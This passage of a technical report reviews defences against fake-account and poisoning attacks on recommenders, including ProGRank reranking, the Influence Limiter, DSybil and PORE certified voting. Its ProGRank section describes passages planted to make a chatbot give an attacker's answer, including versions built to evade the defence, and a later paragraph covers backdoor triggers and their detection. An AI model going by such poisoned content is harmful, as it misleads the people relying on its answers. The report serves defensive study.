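The second penalty depends on how far individual gradients lie from the average, and concentrates on the worst runs. It is 0 in the first case and 5.84 in the second, close to its maximum of 6. The final score is

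new score = original score − w × (sum of the two penalties)

where w = σ(original score − cutoff). The cutoff lies near the top of the scores for that question, and w is supposed to be close to 0 for passages well below it, so that ProGRank corrects only the passages in contention.

The formula doesn't do this, because the original scores only run from −1 to 1. A passage 0.2 above the cutoff has a w of 0.55, and one 0.2 below it has a w of 0.45. The penalties are also large compared with the scores. The unstable passage in the example loses about 3 points, enough to put it below every perfectly stable passage, however irrelevant. Yin and colleagues found that the full formula worked better overall than versions without w or without one of the penalties, but a builder should rescale the scores before using it.

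ProGRank still works very well against attacks. Yin and colleagues tested three attacks on three sets of questions, with 50 genuine passages per question plus the planted ones. They used another language model to judge whether the chatbot gave the attacker's answer. Without a defence, the chatbot did so for 76–91% of questions, depending on the set. With ProGRank, the figure was 0% on all three sets, rising to 1.6–3.4% when the attackers designed their passages to evade ProGRank.

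| Question set | Correct answers under attack, no defence | Correct answers under attack, ProGRank | Answer quality without attack, no defence | Answer quality without attack, ProGRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1% | 39% | 0.440 | 0.304 |
| Natural Questions | 17% | 38% | 0.175 | 0.225 |
| MS MARCO | 8% | 45% | 0.235 | 0.202 |

Each question set has its own measure of answer quality. The loss on HotpotQA is large. A search takes 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 0.9 seconds for GRADA, a rival reranker that also stopped most of the attacks.

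ProGRank needs access to the search model's parameters, or a substitute model that behaves similarly. It should transfer best to recommenders that turn item descriptions into vectors, where a seller can tune the wording much as an attacker tunes a passage. It has no obvious equivalent for Zed's attack on a model like LightGCN, whose input contains no words to hide. Yin and colleagues also don't assume that all planted passages are unstable.

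### When the manipulated item is the stable one

In the shop, the manipulated item is the more stable one. Suppose that after Zed's purchases, the layer hides each of Ana's three purchases in turn, recalculates her scores with the original counting rule, and leaves the hidden item out of the results.

| Hidden purchase | D | T | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
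| B | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

T ranks second every time, though it ties with E when the layer hides B. Counting ties as half places, T moves by half a place and E by a whole one, so a penalty for instability would hurt E, the honest item, more than T. Zed bought all the best-sellers, so he still shares two purchases with Ana whichever one the layer hides. E depends on Dan, who never bought B, so the number of purchases he shares with Ana changes with the hidden item.

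Averaging doesn't help either, because T's mean rank is still second. The layer varies Ana's history, but the distortion is in Zed's.

Varying a user's history is useful when the history is the source of the problem. *Data Augmentation as Free Lunch* (2025) averaged a recommender's predictions over altered versions of each user's history. Substituting some of the items raised the share of users whose next item was in the top ten from 3.8% to 4.4% on beauty products and from 1.6% to 2.5% on sports goods. The model was not retrained, and the test did not involve an attack. *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* cleans a suspect history in several ways, queries the model with each version and combines the results. This can undo the effect of a clickbait purchase, but it assumes that the model itself is well trained.

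A model trained on false data can give the same wrong answer every time. Researchers use this consistency to detect backdoor attacks on image classifiers, in which the attacker trains the model to give a chosen answer whenever a secret pattern appears in the picture. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lays other images over each incoming picture and checks whether the answer changes, as it usually does for an ordinary picture. If the answer stays the same, the method treats the picture as malicious, because the secret pattern seems to override everything else.

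Later work found the same kind of stability in other tests. *SCALE-UP* (2023) multiplies an image's pixel values, *IBD-PSC* (2024) scales up some of the model's parameters, and *SpeechGuard* (2026) alters recordings sent to speech recognition systems. All three treat unusually stable answers as suspicious, so a layer that demotes unstable results would favour the inputs they reject.

Recommenders can have something like a backdoor too. The AlignPoison attack described earlier trains a model to recommend the target after a certain popular item. If that item is the last one in a user's history, changing the earlier items might barely affect the target's rank. Nobody seems to have measured this.

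Some attacks on recommenders are also designed to be stable. Xie and colleagues design their fake profiles to withstand small changes to the model, so the target should keep its place when a defender makes such changes. The attack in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) still worked when the attacker didn't know the model's parameters, so it probably doesn't depend on their exact values.

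Many items are unstable even when no one is manipulating them. *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems* (2021) trained matrix factorisation models on the same data from different random starting values. On three of five datasets, more than half of the items in users' top-ten lists changed. The vectors of unpopular items depended most on the starting values, because training updates them less often. *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (2022) found that one small random change to the training data altered every user's list. A layer that penalises movement between model versions will therefore tend to hide niche products, whether or not there is an attack. ConsisRec's test of vector stability has the same weakness.

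Before using instability as a penalty, a builder should plant fake accounts in a copy of the data, retrain the recommender on it, and compare how much the items those accounts promote change rank across repeated queries with how much genuine items of similar popularity do. If the promoted items change rank less, the penalty will fall harder on the genuine items and help the attacker.

### Adjusting the model for each user

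If the fault is in the trained model, a defender can try changing the model just before it makes a recommendation. *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (Xu, Wu and Lian, 2024; first released in 2023) does this separately for each user. The method finds the user's neighbours, who are the other users with the closest vectors, trains the model a little further on the neighbours' data, and makes the recommendations. It then restores the original parameters before serving the next user. Most of the tests on film ratings used 12 neighbours.

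The defender needs the parameters, the training data and the ability to train, so this goes beyond correcting the output. The stored base recommender stays the same, but Ana's list comes from a temporary variant of it.

Xu and colleagues added about 3% fake users to four datasets and promoted five unpopular items. On MovieLens-1M with matrix factorisation, four of the seven attacks put the average target in the top 50 for more than 97% of users. After the defence, those four attacks did so for 0.1% to 4.2% of users. These base models were far easier to manipulate than LightGCN was in Xie and colleagues' tests, though those tests used fewer fake accounts and shorter lists.

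The defence was weaker in other cases. An attack called MixInf, which builds fake profiles by blending real users' ratings, still reached 56% of MovieLens-1M users after the defence. On FilmTrust, a small film-ratings dataset, a related attack reached 90% of users before the defence and 89% after it. Both results were for matrix factorisation, and the neural models usually did better.

Blended profiles may be hard to remove because they end up among the neighbours. Xu and colleagues assume that most of a user's neighbours are genuine, but in the shop Zed shares more purchases with Ana than anyone else does, so further training on her closest neighbours would start with Zed's data. Their theorem doesn't rule this out, because it limits how far the adjusted model can be from the best fit to the neighbours' data, and if Zed is a neighbour, the best fit includes T.

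Accuracy under attack mostly did not fall, and it roughly doubled for one neural model on MovieLens-1M, from about 6% to 12%. As with ConsisRec, some of that gain may come from adding a second, more personal ranking stage rather than from removing the attack. On Yelp, the largest dataset, the time per user rose from 0.007 to 0.056 seconds for matrix factorisation and from 0.16 to 1.27 seconds for the slowest model.

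### Normalising the ratings before and after

A defence can use less computation by removing one way of gaining influence before the model processes the data. In *Imposing Consistency Properties on Blackbox Systems with Applications to SVD-Based Recommender Systems*, Nguyen and Uhlmann (2023) add one simple step before the recommender and another after it. The first converts the ratings to a standard form, and the second reverses the conversion on the predictions. The recommender can be a black box and has to run only once.

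Suppose Ana rates three films 1, 2 and 3. If she adds 2 to each rating, they become 3, 4 and 5. Her preferences haven't changed, but in some recommenders the larger numbers give her more influence over what other people see. Subtracting her average gives −1, 0 and 1 in both cases, so the increase gives her no extra influence. The wrapper shifts the rows and columns of the whole rating table until each sums to zero, and adds the shifts back afterwards. A second version multiplies instead of adding, which cancels the effect of someone scaling up all their ratings.

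On two MovieLens datasets, both versions reduced the average error of the predicted ratings. Nguyen and Uhlmann did not simulate an attack, and they acknowledge that no method makes a system immune to false data. The wrapper stops Ana from gaining influence by inflating all her ratings, but it doesn't stop Zed from opening an account and rating T above everything else. It also doesn't help a shop that records only purchases, because every entry is already a 1.

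## Limiting how much each rater can change a prediction

A defender can let Zed rate whatever he likes, without normalising his ratings, but give them very little effect until they have helped to predict what Ana wants. *The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) describes an early layer of this kind that runs on top of an existing recommender.

The Influence Limiter borrows from prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price serves as a forecast. A trader who moves the price towards the truth makes money and can place larger bets next time. Similarly, a rater who moves a prediction towards the truth earns influence. In *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Huang and Shoham propose a simpler rule for traders, which caps everyone's effect at the same amount. Applied to raters, a cap low enough to stop Zed would also limit honest customers, however reliable they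 turned out to be.

### The update rule

Suppose the shop now asks for a thumbs up or down, and the base recommender predicts the probability that Ana will like each item. For Ana, the layer gives every other rater a reputation R that starts at c/n. Here n is the number of fake accounts the shop wants to withstand, and c is the total damage it will accept from them.

When someone rates an item, the base recommender makes a new prediction, q. The layer moves its own prediction, p, only part of the way there:

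new p = (1 − β) × p + β × q, where β = min(1, R)

If Ana later rates the item herself, the layer compares her verdict v (1 for a like, 0 for a dislike) with the predictions before and after the rating:

R ← R + β × [(v − p)² − (v − q)²]

In this second rule, p is the layer's prediction just before the rating. The rater gains reputation if q was closer to Ana's verdict than p was and loses reputation if q was further away.

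### Five honest ratings and five dishonest ones

With c = 1 and n = 10, every rater starts with a reputation of 0.1. In this simplified example, every item starts at 0.5, and a thumbs up moves the base recommender's prediction to 0.8. If Ana likes the item, the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.04 and the rater's reputation grows by 21%. If she doesn't, the error rises to 0.64 and the reputation shrinks by 39%.

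Ben gives a thumbs up to five items, and Ana likes four of them. Zed promotes five other items, and she dislikes them all.

| Rating | Ben's R | Prediction after Ben's rating | Ana's verdict | Zed's R | Prediction after Zed's rating | Ana's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.530 | Like | 0.100 | 0.530 | Dislike |
| 2 | 0.121 | 0.536 | Like | 0.061 | 0.518 | Dislike |
| 3 | 0.146 | 0.544 | Dislike | 0.037 | 0.511 | Dislike |
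| 4 | 0.089 | 0.527 | Like | 0.023 | 0.507 | Dislike |
| 5 | 0.108 | 0.532 | Like | 0.014 | 0.504 | Dislike |
| End | 0.131 | | | 0.008 | | |

Zed's five ratings add 0.072 to the total squared error. If he carried on forever, he could only bring that to 0.078.

If Zed first rated three items honestly, his reputation would rise to 0.177, and his first lie would then move a prediction to 0.553 instead of 0.530. But his three honest ratings would have reduced the error by 0.106, and two lies after them would add back only 0.089.

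### Why the damage has a limit

The guarantee depends on two properties of the rule. First, a reputation can't fall below zero. The squared error is always between 0 and 1, so a rating lowers the reputation by at most β, which is never more than R.

Second, raters never earn more than they contribute. Because squared error is convex, moving a prediction a fraction β of the way to q gives at least that fraction of the full improvement or at most that fraction of the full harm. Zed's first honest rating would reduce the error by 0.029 but earn him 0.021. His first lie in the table adds 0.031 to the error and loses him 0.039.

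An account can therefore do at most c/n more harm than good, where c/n is its starting reputation, so n accounts can do at most c of net damage in total. Resnick and Sami call such a system (n, c)-robust in a 2008 summary of their work, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*. The guarantee holds no matter how few raters are honest. They add that raters who want to maximize their influence do best by rating honestly.

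A shop still has to choose c carefully, because the total error can stay small even when the prediction for one item changes a lot. Suppose ten new accounts all promote T, and the base recommender predicts 0.8 throughout. Each account closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so T's prediction for Ana climbs from 0.5 to 0.695. This adds 0.23 to the squared error, well within the limit of 1, but the higher prediction could easily put T at the top of her list. With c = 0.1, the same ten accounts would move T only to 0.529.

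The limit also applies to each user separately. Zed's accounts can do the same damage to Ben's predictions and to everyone else's, so we can infer little about target exposure from the guarantee.

### What genuine raters lose

A low starting reputation also wastes information from Ben's early ratings. If he keeps being right four times out of five, his reputation grows by about 31% with every five ratings. He needs about 43 ratings to get from 0.1 to full influence, 86 from 0.01 and 129 from 0.001. Lowering the starting reputation to a tenth therefore lets the system withstand ten times as many fake accounts, while Ben needs only about 43 more ratings to reach full influence.

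That is the logarithm in Resnick and Sami's upper bound, under which the layer discards at most order log(n/c) of information from each genuine rater. Information here means the reduction in prediction error that the rater would have brought with full influence. The bound comes from a lemma in the appendix to their 2007 paper. For squared error, the expected growth in the logarithm of a reputation is at least half the expected reduction in error. In the example, the growth is 0.054 per rating and half the error reduction is 0.045. So by the time Ben reaches full influence, he has offered at most roughly 2 × ln(n/c) of error reduction, and the layer can't have discarded more than that.

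Even a logarithmic requirement is hard to meet when ratings are scarce. MovieLens-1M has about 165 ratings per user, and Ben earns reputation with Ana only from films that he rates before she does. Few pairs of users will share 43 such films, let alone 129. On data like this, the layer would limit most genuine raters' influence on predictions for most of the people they could help. Resnick and Sami list how to safely combine evidence from several users as an open problem.

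### Why no method can withstand unlimited fake accounts

Resnick and Sami (2008) proved in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* that any (n, c)-robust method must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information on the order of log(n/c) from each genuine rater.

The proof uses attackers who rate at random. If 1,000 fake accounts choose each rating by coin toss, about 31 will have a perfect record after five ratings, and about one will after ten. An expert who has been right ten times in a row then has the same record as the luckiest fake account, so the two can't be told apart.

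Of n guessers, about n/2ᵏ have a perfect record after k ratings. If the recommender fully trusts everyone with a perfect record, each of those guessers can do substantial damage on the next item. To keep the total damage near c, the recommender has to wait until k is about log₂(n/c) before fully trusting anyone, and until then it must restrict the expert as well.

With a million guessers, the wait is about 20 ratings instead of 10. If the number of accounts is unlimited, some guesser will match any record Ben can build, so a robust recommender would have to ignore him and every other genuine rater forever. It would then have nothing to base recommendations on.

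The defender therefore has to use something other than ratings to limit the number of accounts or their combined weight. Charging for each account may not be enough. *Anduin* (2026), a paper on a reputation system for marketplaces where AI agents trade, considers a simple ranking that counts how many of a buyer's fellow customers have paid each seller. An attacker needs two tiny payments per fake account to take the top place. At one cent per payment, using 1,000 fake accounts would cost $20.

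*Deliberative Curation* (2026) gives every new account in a shared knowledge base a minimal weight, which the account can increase by making contributions that others review. The paper acknowledges that enough accounts with minimal weight can still outvote established members, and that waiting periods do little to deter a patient attacker.

*Web3Recommend* (2023) relies on trust links between users. Its ranking method limits what an attacker can gain through an existing link to a genuine user, no matter how many fake accounts are behind that link. This is consistent with the 2008 result, because fake accounts can't create the evidence that a link from a genuine user provides.

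### Damage that the guarantee doesn't count

Resnick and Sami count only the immediate change that each rating makes. They acknowledge that a rating can also distort later predictions, and that an attacker who knows how the base recommender works can plan for this.

Suppose Zed promotes T before anyone else rates it. The base recommender's prediction jumps to 0.8, but the layer's prediction moves only to 0.53. Ben then gives T a thumbs down, which lowers the base recommender's prediction to 0.7. Because Ben has full influence by now, the layer's prediction moves all the way to the base recommender's, rising from 0.53 to 0.7. If Ana dislikes T, Ben loses 0.21 of his reputation and Zed loses only 0.039.

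A builder could reduce this problem by applying only the change that Ben causes. His rating lowered the base recommender's prediction by 0.1, so the layer would lower its own from 0.53 to 0.43. The damage limit would still hold, since the argument for it works for any q between 0 and 1, but the bound on lost information might not. The fix is also incomplete, because Zed's ratings may have changed how the base recommender weighs Ben's.

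Attackers can also earn reputation for information that would have arrived anyway. *DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) criticises this feature of the design. If everyone is about to praise a new best-seller, Zed can gain reputation by rating it first, although his rating improves the prediction for only an hour. He can then use that reputation to promote T. He has done no net harm by the layer's accounting, but Ana would have been better off without him.

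A rater can also gain by rating second. If Ben has full influence and moves a prediction to 0.8, Zed gains nothing by copying him. But if Ben is new, the layer's prediction is still only 0.53 after his rating, and Zed gains 0.018 by copying him, nearly as much as Ben's 0.021.

The guarantee also lets an attacker build up reputation before attacking an item. Once Zed's reputation reaches 1, he can move T to 0.8 on Ana's list in a single step. Resnick and Sami chose to limit net damage instead of damage to any one item because this lets reliable raters gain influence over time. This is reasonable for overall accuracy, but most shilling attacks target only a few items.

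### What the shop has to supply

The layer needs the ratings in the order they arrived, the base recommender's prediction after each one, and Ana's own later verdict. The table of access levels lists this as replaying the rating history.

A counting rule can recompute its predictions after every rating. A trained model such as LightGCN usually learns from a large batch, so the shop sees the combined effect of the day's ratings but not how much each rater contributed. Retraining after every rating would solve this in principle but would rarely be practical. The layer also has to store a reputation for each pair of rater and recipient, unless it groups people who get the same recommendations.

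Delayed feedback weakens the guarantee. If Zed promotes ten bad items before Ana has judged any of them, he can use his starting reputation of 0.1 ten times and add 0.31 to the error, three times his allowance. To prevent this, the shop could set aside part of a rater's reputation for each rating until Ana judges the item. But if she never judges it, honest raters would lose the use of the reputation set aside.

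Missing feedback can also protect an attacker. If Zed gives a good item a thumbs down and it drops off Ana's list, she never rates it, so he is never penalised for lying. Likewise, Ben gets no credit for warning her about a bad item that she then doesn't see.

Kutty and Sami, in *A Prediction Market Approach to Learning with Sequential Advice*, address this by raising the predictions for a small random share of items, ε, just enough for the user to see them. The expected damage is still limited, but honest raters take much longer to gain full influence. The main term in the information they lose is 2 × ln(n/c)/ε in this report's notation, so with ε at 5%, it is 20 times what it would be if Ana rated everything. Ana also has to look at some items the system expects her to dislike. The analysis assumes that each honest rater combines all the earlier information perfectly, which Kutty and Sami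 call a strong assumption.

### Later tests and other reputation limits

Nobody seems to have published a test of the original rule on a modern recommender. The closest is *Analysis of Probabilistic News Recommender Systems* (Prawesh and Padmanabhan, 2012), which adapted the idea to a news site's "most popular" list. The paper simulated 1,500 readers and 200 articles, ten of which appeared on the list. An attacker added fake clicks to the article in eleventh place, which was one click short of getting on the list.

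Their version reduces the weight of clicks on any article that gains them unusually fast. It coped with 50 fake clicks about as well as a rival method that picks articles at random in proportion to their clicks. But it could miss an attack with only 10 fake clicks, which may be enough to move an article so close to the list onto it. Because this version keeps no record of individual readers, the results are only weak evidence about the original rule.

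DSybil is a more thorough alternative. New accounts start with no trust, and each vote recommends an item. If the combined trust of an item's voters reaches a threshold, the system can recommend it. If no item reaches the threshold, the system picks one at random. When Ana likes a random pick, the system doubles the trust of the voters who already had some and divides a small starting amount among those who had none. When she dislikes a recommendation, its voters lose half their trust.

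If Ana likes an item that had already reached the threshold, nobody gains trust, because she didn't need more votes to find it. Attackers therefore can't build trust by voting for items the system already recommends.

Yu and colleagues prove that DSybil makes at most on the order of D × log M bad recommendations, where M is the largest number of fake votes on any one item and D is the smallest number of like-minded users whose votes cover most of the good items. They also prove that no method can achieve a lower order. DSybil can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts over time, but only if M stays limited, because the bound grows with log M.

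Yu and colleagues used a year of data from the news site Digg to calculate that about 12% of DSybil's recommendations would be bad under the worst possible attack, even with ten billion fake votes on each story. The figure would be about 6% for a user who had used the system for a day before the attack began. A shop could still use its base recommender to choose among items that reach DSybil's threshold, since the guarantee allows any method of choosing among them. However, DSybil suits services where people judge many items a day as simply good or bad, and Yu and colleagues exclude sites like Amazon that need finer ratings.

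*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) accounts for later effects, not just immediate damage. It compares what honest users actually get with what they would have got if they had known from the start whom and what to trust. Its protocol decides whether each proposed recommendation should go ahead, so an existing recommender could make the proposals.

This guarantee is broader, but it allows the damage to grow with use. Over k interactions per user, each dishonest user can reduce the honest users' total payoff by up to order k^(2/3), and Christiano proves that no protocol can lower this bound below order k^(1/2). For 1,000 interactions these are about 100 and 32, before multiplying by constants and by the largest possible payoff. The protocol only accepts or rejects proposals, so it doesn't help a customer choose the best of several hundred similar offers.

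Some base recommenders limit manipulation without a separate layer. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, studied "linear" methods, whose predictions are a weighted mix of what they would learn from the honest data alone and from the fake data alone. As Ana rates more items, it becomes clearer which of the two describes her, and the weight on the fake data shrinks. If a share r of the data is fake and Ana has rated m items, the average distortion is at most

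(1/m) × ln(1/(1 − r))

If every new user rated at least 21 items first, a system that normally predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time would stay at 75% or better with 10% fake data. These accuracies are averages over items, so predictions for a single targeted item could still be badly distorted.

Nearest-neighbour methods, which predict from the most similar users, lack this protection because Ana's new ratings may remove honest neighbours and leave the fake ones. They are also among the easiest methods to recompute after each rating, so they are the most natural ones to try with the Influence Limiter.

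## Voting across many copies of the base recommender

A shop can also limit the influence of fake accounts without tracking anyone's reputation. It trains many copies of the base recommender, each on a small random group of customers, and lets the copies vote on what to recommend. If the groups are small and fake accounts are few, most groups contain no fake accounts, so their copies vote as they would have without the attack. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to guarantee how much of a user's recommendation list survives any attack by a given number of fake accounts.

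PORE works with any training algorithm without altering it, but the shop has to run that algorithm thousands of times. This requires retraining, the highest access level, and is near the limit of what counts as post-processing. Averaging repeated queries to one model is easier, but Zed has already influenced that model.

### One vote per group

Suppose each group consists of three of the shop's five customers. There are ten such groups, and six of them include Ana. Each copy uses the counting rule and votes for the item it scores highest for her:

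| Ana's group also includes | Scores for Ana | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, Cara | D 4 | D |
| Ben, Dan | D 2, E 2 | D |
| Ben, Eli | D 3, F 1 | D |
| Cara, Dan | D 2, E 2 | D |
| Cara, Eli | D 3, F 1 | D |
| Dan, Eli | E 2, D 1, F 1 | E |

Alphabetical order breaks the ties. D gets five votes and E gets one, so Ana sees D and E. The copies trained on the four groups without Ana cast no votes for her. Many recommenders can only recommend items to users in their training data, so PORE treats those copies' lists for her as empty.

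When Zed joins, four new groups include both him and Ana. The six old groups vote as before. Zed's original purchases (A, B, C, D and T) do not help him, because D beats or ties with T in all four new groups. But if he leaves out D, all four vote for T. D then has five votes, T has four and E has one, so Ana sees D and T.

Zed can influence only four votes, so no other purchases could do more damage. One fake account can therefore replace E on Ana's list but never remove D.

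### The certified intersection size

Jia and colleagues express the guarantee as a number for each user, the certified intersection size r. It starts from a set of good items, which can be either the list the user would see without an attack or the items the user chose in held-out data. For every possible attack with at most e fake accounts,

number of good items in the top-K list ≥ r

In the shop, with D and E as the good items and one fake account, r is 1.

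If the good items are the user's held-out choices, r also gives a minimum for accuracy. Precision@K is the share of the K recommended items that are among these choices, so it is at least r/K. Recall is at least r divided by the number of held-out choices. Averaging these minimums over genuine users gives the certified precision and certified recall.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every genuine rating and every detail of the algorithm, and each fake account rates every item. An attacker who adapts to the defence therefore needs more than e fake accounts to break the guarantee.

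### Counting the votes an attacker can add

The proof follows the same steps as the shop example. Groups without fakes produce the same models as before, so no item loses any votes.

The attacker gains only the tainted groups, which contain Ana and at least one fake. Let x be the number of tainted groups divided by the number of clean groups that include Ana. With n genuine users and groups of size s,

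x = C(n + e − 1, s − 1) / C(n − 1, s − 1) − 1

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. In the shop, x is 10/6 − 1, or 4/6.

For fewer than r good items to remain on a list of K, at least K − r + 1 other items must get as many votes as the good item in rth place. These other items have to share the tainted votes if each copy votes for only one item. At least r good items therefore survive if

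q > (Q + x) / (K − r + 1)

Here q is the rth good item's share of Ana's votes before the attack, and Q is the combined share of the K − r + 1 strongest other items. (The full theorem also tries the test on just the weaker ones among those items, which sometimes gives a better result.)

The attack is much harder when the attacker has to split votes between items. With two fake accounts in the shop, there are nine tainted groups and D has five votes. One item could take all nine tainted votes and beat D. But to remove both D and E from a list of two, the attacker needs two other items with at least five votes each. That takes ten votes and the attacker has only nine, so at least one of D and E stays.

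The same calculation works on a larger scale, with 6,040 genuine users, groups of 200 and 10 fake accounts, which makes x about 0.40. Suppose three films that Ana would like have 30%, 20% and 10% of her votes, seven other films have 5% each, and the last 5% is spread thinly. To remove even one of the three, the attacker needs eight other films with at least 10% each. The eight strongest start with about 35% between them and can gain 40%, which averages just over 9% each, so all three films stay. The guarantee falls to two films with 20 fake accounts, one with 30 and none with 40.

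### How large to make the groups

The chance that a random group contains no fakes is roughly (1 − s/n)^e, so it falls quickly as groups get larger. The table uses 6,040 genuine users and lists of ten. Its last two columns show the largest number of good items that PORE could guarantee if those items shared all of Ana's votes evenly. With r such items, each has 1/r of the votes, so the guarantee holds only if x is less than (K − r + 1)/r.

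| Group size | Groups without fakes (10 fakes) | Groups without fakes (60 fakes) | Most good items guaranteed (10 fakes) | Most good items guaranteed (60 fakes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 61% | 10 | 6 |
| 200 | 71% | 13% | 7 | 1 |
| 500 | 42% | 0.6% | 4 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 0.002% | 1 | 0 |

Sixty fake users make up 1% of users, the same share as in several of the attacks described earlier. For a dataset with this many users, Jia and colleagues use a default group size of 500, and at that size PORE gives no guarantee against 28 or more fake users.

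Small groups also have drawbacks. A copy trained on 50 people may have no data from anyone who rated an obscure film. As with the Influence Limiter, withstanding more fakes means using less information from genuine customers. Ana also gets fewer votes, because the share of groups that include her is s/n, which is 3.3% for groups of 200 and 0.8% for groups of 50. The shop therefore has to train more copies to measure her votes accurately. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, larger groups gave better guarantees against very few fakes, but the guarantees fell faster as fakes were added.

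The shop must also choose how many items each copy votes for. With ten votes per copy, several good items can each appear in nearly all of Ana's lists, which helps against one or two fakes. But every tainted group also gets ten votes, so the guarantee for a list of ten ends once tainted groups outnumber clean ones (x = 1). With one vote per copy, the guarantee can last until x reaches 10. Jia and colleagues found this pattern in their tests and chose one vote as the default.

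### Estimating the vote from a sample

There are far too many possible groups of 200 to train a model on each, so Jia and colleagues draw 100,000 groups at random. They count how often each item appears for Ana and use the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate a confidence interval for its true share. They then assume the worst case, taking the low end of the interval for good items and the high end for all others.

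There is at most a 0.1% chance that any user's certified intersection size is wrong. With 6,040 users and 3,952 films, there are about 24 million intervals, so each can have only about a 4 in 100 billion chance of failing, which makes the intervals wide. With groups of 500, Ana gets about 8,300 votes from the 100,000 copies. If a film gets 30% of them, its interval runs from about 26% to 34%. With 1,000 copies, she gets about 83 votes, and the interval for the same film runs from about 6% to nearly 90%.

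Proving the guarantee takes far more copies than making accurate recommendations. Jia and colleagues found that, without an attack, accuracy was similar with few copies and with many. A shop could therefore train far fewer copies and still have them vote, but the guarantee would be weaker or absent.

The guarantee applies to the vote across all possible groups, but even with 100,000 copies, the shop sees only a sample of that vote. An item that should stay on the list by a narrow margin might therefore still drop off.

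### Results on MovieLens

Jia and colleagues tested PORE with two base algorithms, item-based recommendation and Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR). Item-based recommendation suggests films whose ratings resemble those of films the user has already rated. BPR learns vectors with the same pairwise loss as ConsisRec. They trained the copies on 75% of each user's ratings and held out the rest for testing. They used two datasets, MovieLens-1M and the smaller MovieLens-100k, which has 943 users and 1,682 films.

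Without an attack, voting cost almost no accuracy:

| | Precision@10, one model | Precision@10, voting | Recall@10, one model | Recall@10, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k, item-based | 0.331 | 0.333 | 0.176 | 0.178 |
| MovieLens-100k, BPR | 0.350 | 0.352 | 0.182 | 0.173 |
| MovieLens-1M, item-based | 0.270 | 0.263 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| MovieLens-1M, BPR | 0.324 | 0.363 | 0.118 | 0.119 |

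The largest change is a 12% rise in BPR's precision on MovieLens-1M. These figures come from groups of 300 and 1,000, whereas the default sizes for the guarantees were 200 and 500. Jia and colleagues report similar accuracy for different sizes, but a shop should check accuracy at the size it plans to use. With groups of 1,000, PORE can guarantee at most one good item in ten against 10 fakes.

The guaranteed accuracy is much lower than the clean accuracy. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) measured the guarantees on MovieLens-100k, using an item-based recommender trained on 85% of the ratings. It compared PORE with its own method, which assumes that each fake account rates at most ten films.

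| Fake accounts | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORE, certified precision@10 | 0.203 | 0.056 | 0.038 | 0.015 |
| Lai et al., certified precision@10 | 0.209 | 0.081 | 0.053 | 0.018 |
| PORE, certified recall@10 | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| Lai et al., certified recall@10 | 0.174 | 0.074 | 0.051 | 0.021 |

Without fake accounts, a list of ten films contains on average two from the user's held-out choices. With three fake accounts, the guaranteed number falls to an average of about half a film per user. With ten, equal to about 1% of users, it falls to 0.15, so at least 85% of users have no guarantee.

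These are worst-case figures, and a real attack may do far less damage. Jia and colleagues calculated the guarantees from clean data and did not simulate any attacks, so their experiments don't measure how well voting works against the attacks that shops face.

Lai and colleagues' method removes users at random and then removes some of the remaining users' ratings. A fake account doesn't affect a model if the method removes either the account or all of its ratings from the model's training data. If the method removes each user and each rating with a probability of 80%, it keeps ten fake accounts with ten ratings each out of a model's training data about 14% of the time. Removing only users would do so 11% of the time.

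This kind of deletion also suits recommenders better than adding random noise to the input, the usual way of certifying image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues point out that noise is hard to apply to a recommender's inputs because they are discrete.

A shop could enforce the ten-rating assumption by training on at most ten ratings from each account. But the average MovieLens-1M user has rated far more films than that, so this cap would discard most of that dataset. A higher cap would keep more data but weaken the guarantee.

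### Why ordinary bagging guarantees nothing here

PORE is a form of bagging, which trains models on random samples of the data and takes a majority vote of their predictions. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) had already proved a guarantee against data poisoning for bagged classifiers in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, the guarantee certified 91.1% accuracy even if an attacker changed, deleted or added 100 training examples.

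Jia and colleagues compared PORE with the classifier guarantee, which they applied to recommenders by treating each user as an input and each item as a possible label. The classifier guarantee's certified accuracy fell to zero with a single fake account. The researchers attribute PORE's advantage to the way it considers several items together.

That helps, but the arithmetic shows a more basic reason for the zero. Under the classifier theorem, an item is sure to stay ahead of another after an attacker adds e records only if its lead, as a share of all groups, is greater than

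(1 + e/n)^s − 1

With one fake account, 943 users and groups of 200, the required lead is 23.6%. No item can have such a lead, because Ana is in at most 21.2% of the groups. The same problem arises with any dataset when groups have more than one member. For n users and groups of s, the required lead is (1 + 1/n)^s − 1, which is then greater than s/n, the maximum share of groups that include Ana.

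The classifier theorem assumes that every tainted group can vote on Ana's list, even groups that don't include her. PORE excludes the groups without her, which alone reduces the necessary lead from 23.6% to 5.7%. Considering several items together reduces it further.

### Promotion of a chosen item

PORE guarantees a minimum number of good items in a user's recommendations, but it does not restrict which items fill the remaining places. In the shop, Ana keeps D, but T can still take second place. Even a guarantee of seven good items in ten leaves three places for an attacker's targets. Jia and colleagues leave promotion attacks to future work, where the aim would be to guarantee an upper limit on the targets' exposure.

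The same vote count gives a simple version of that limit. A target can gain at most x, measured as a multiple of Ana's clean votes, so it can't get onto her list if the last item there leads it by more than x. Target exposure is therefore at most the number of users for whom that lead is x or less.

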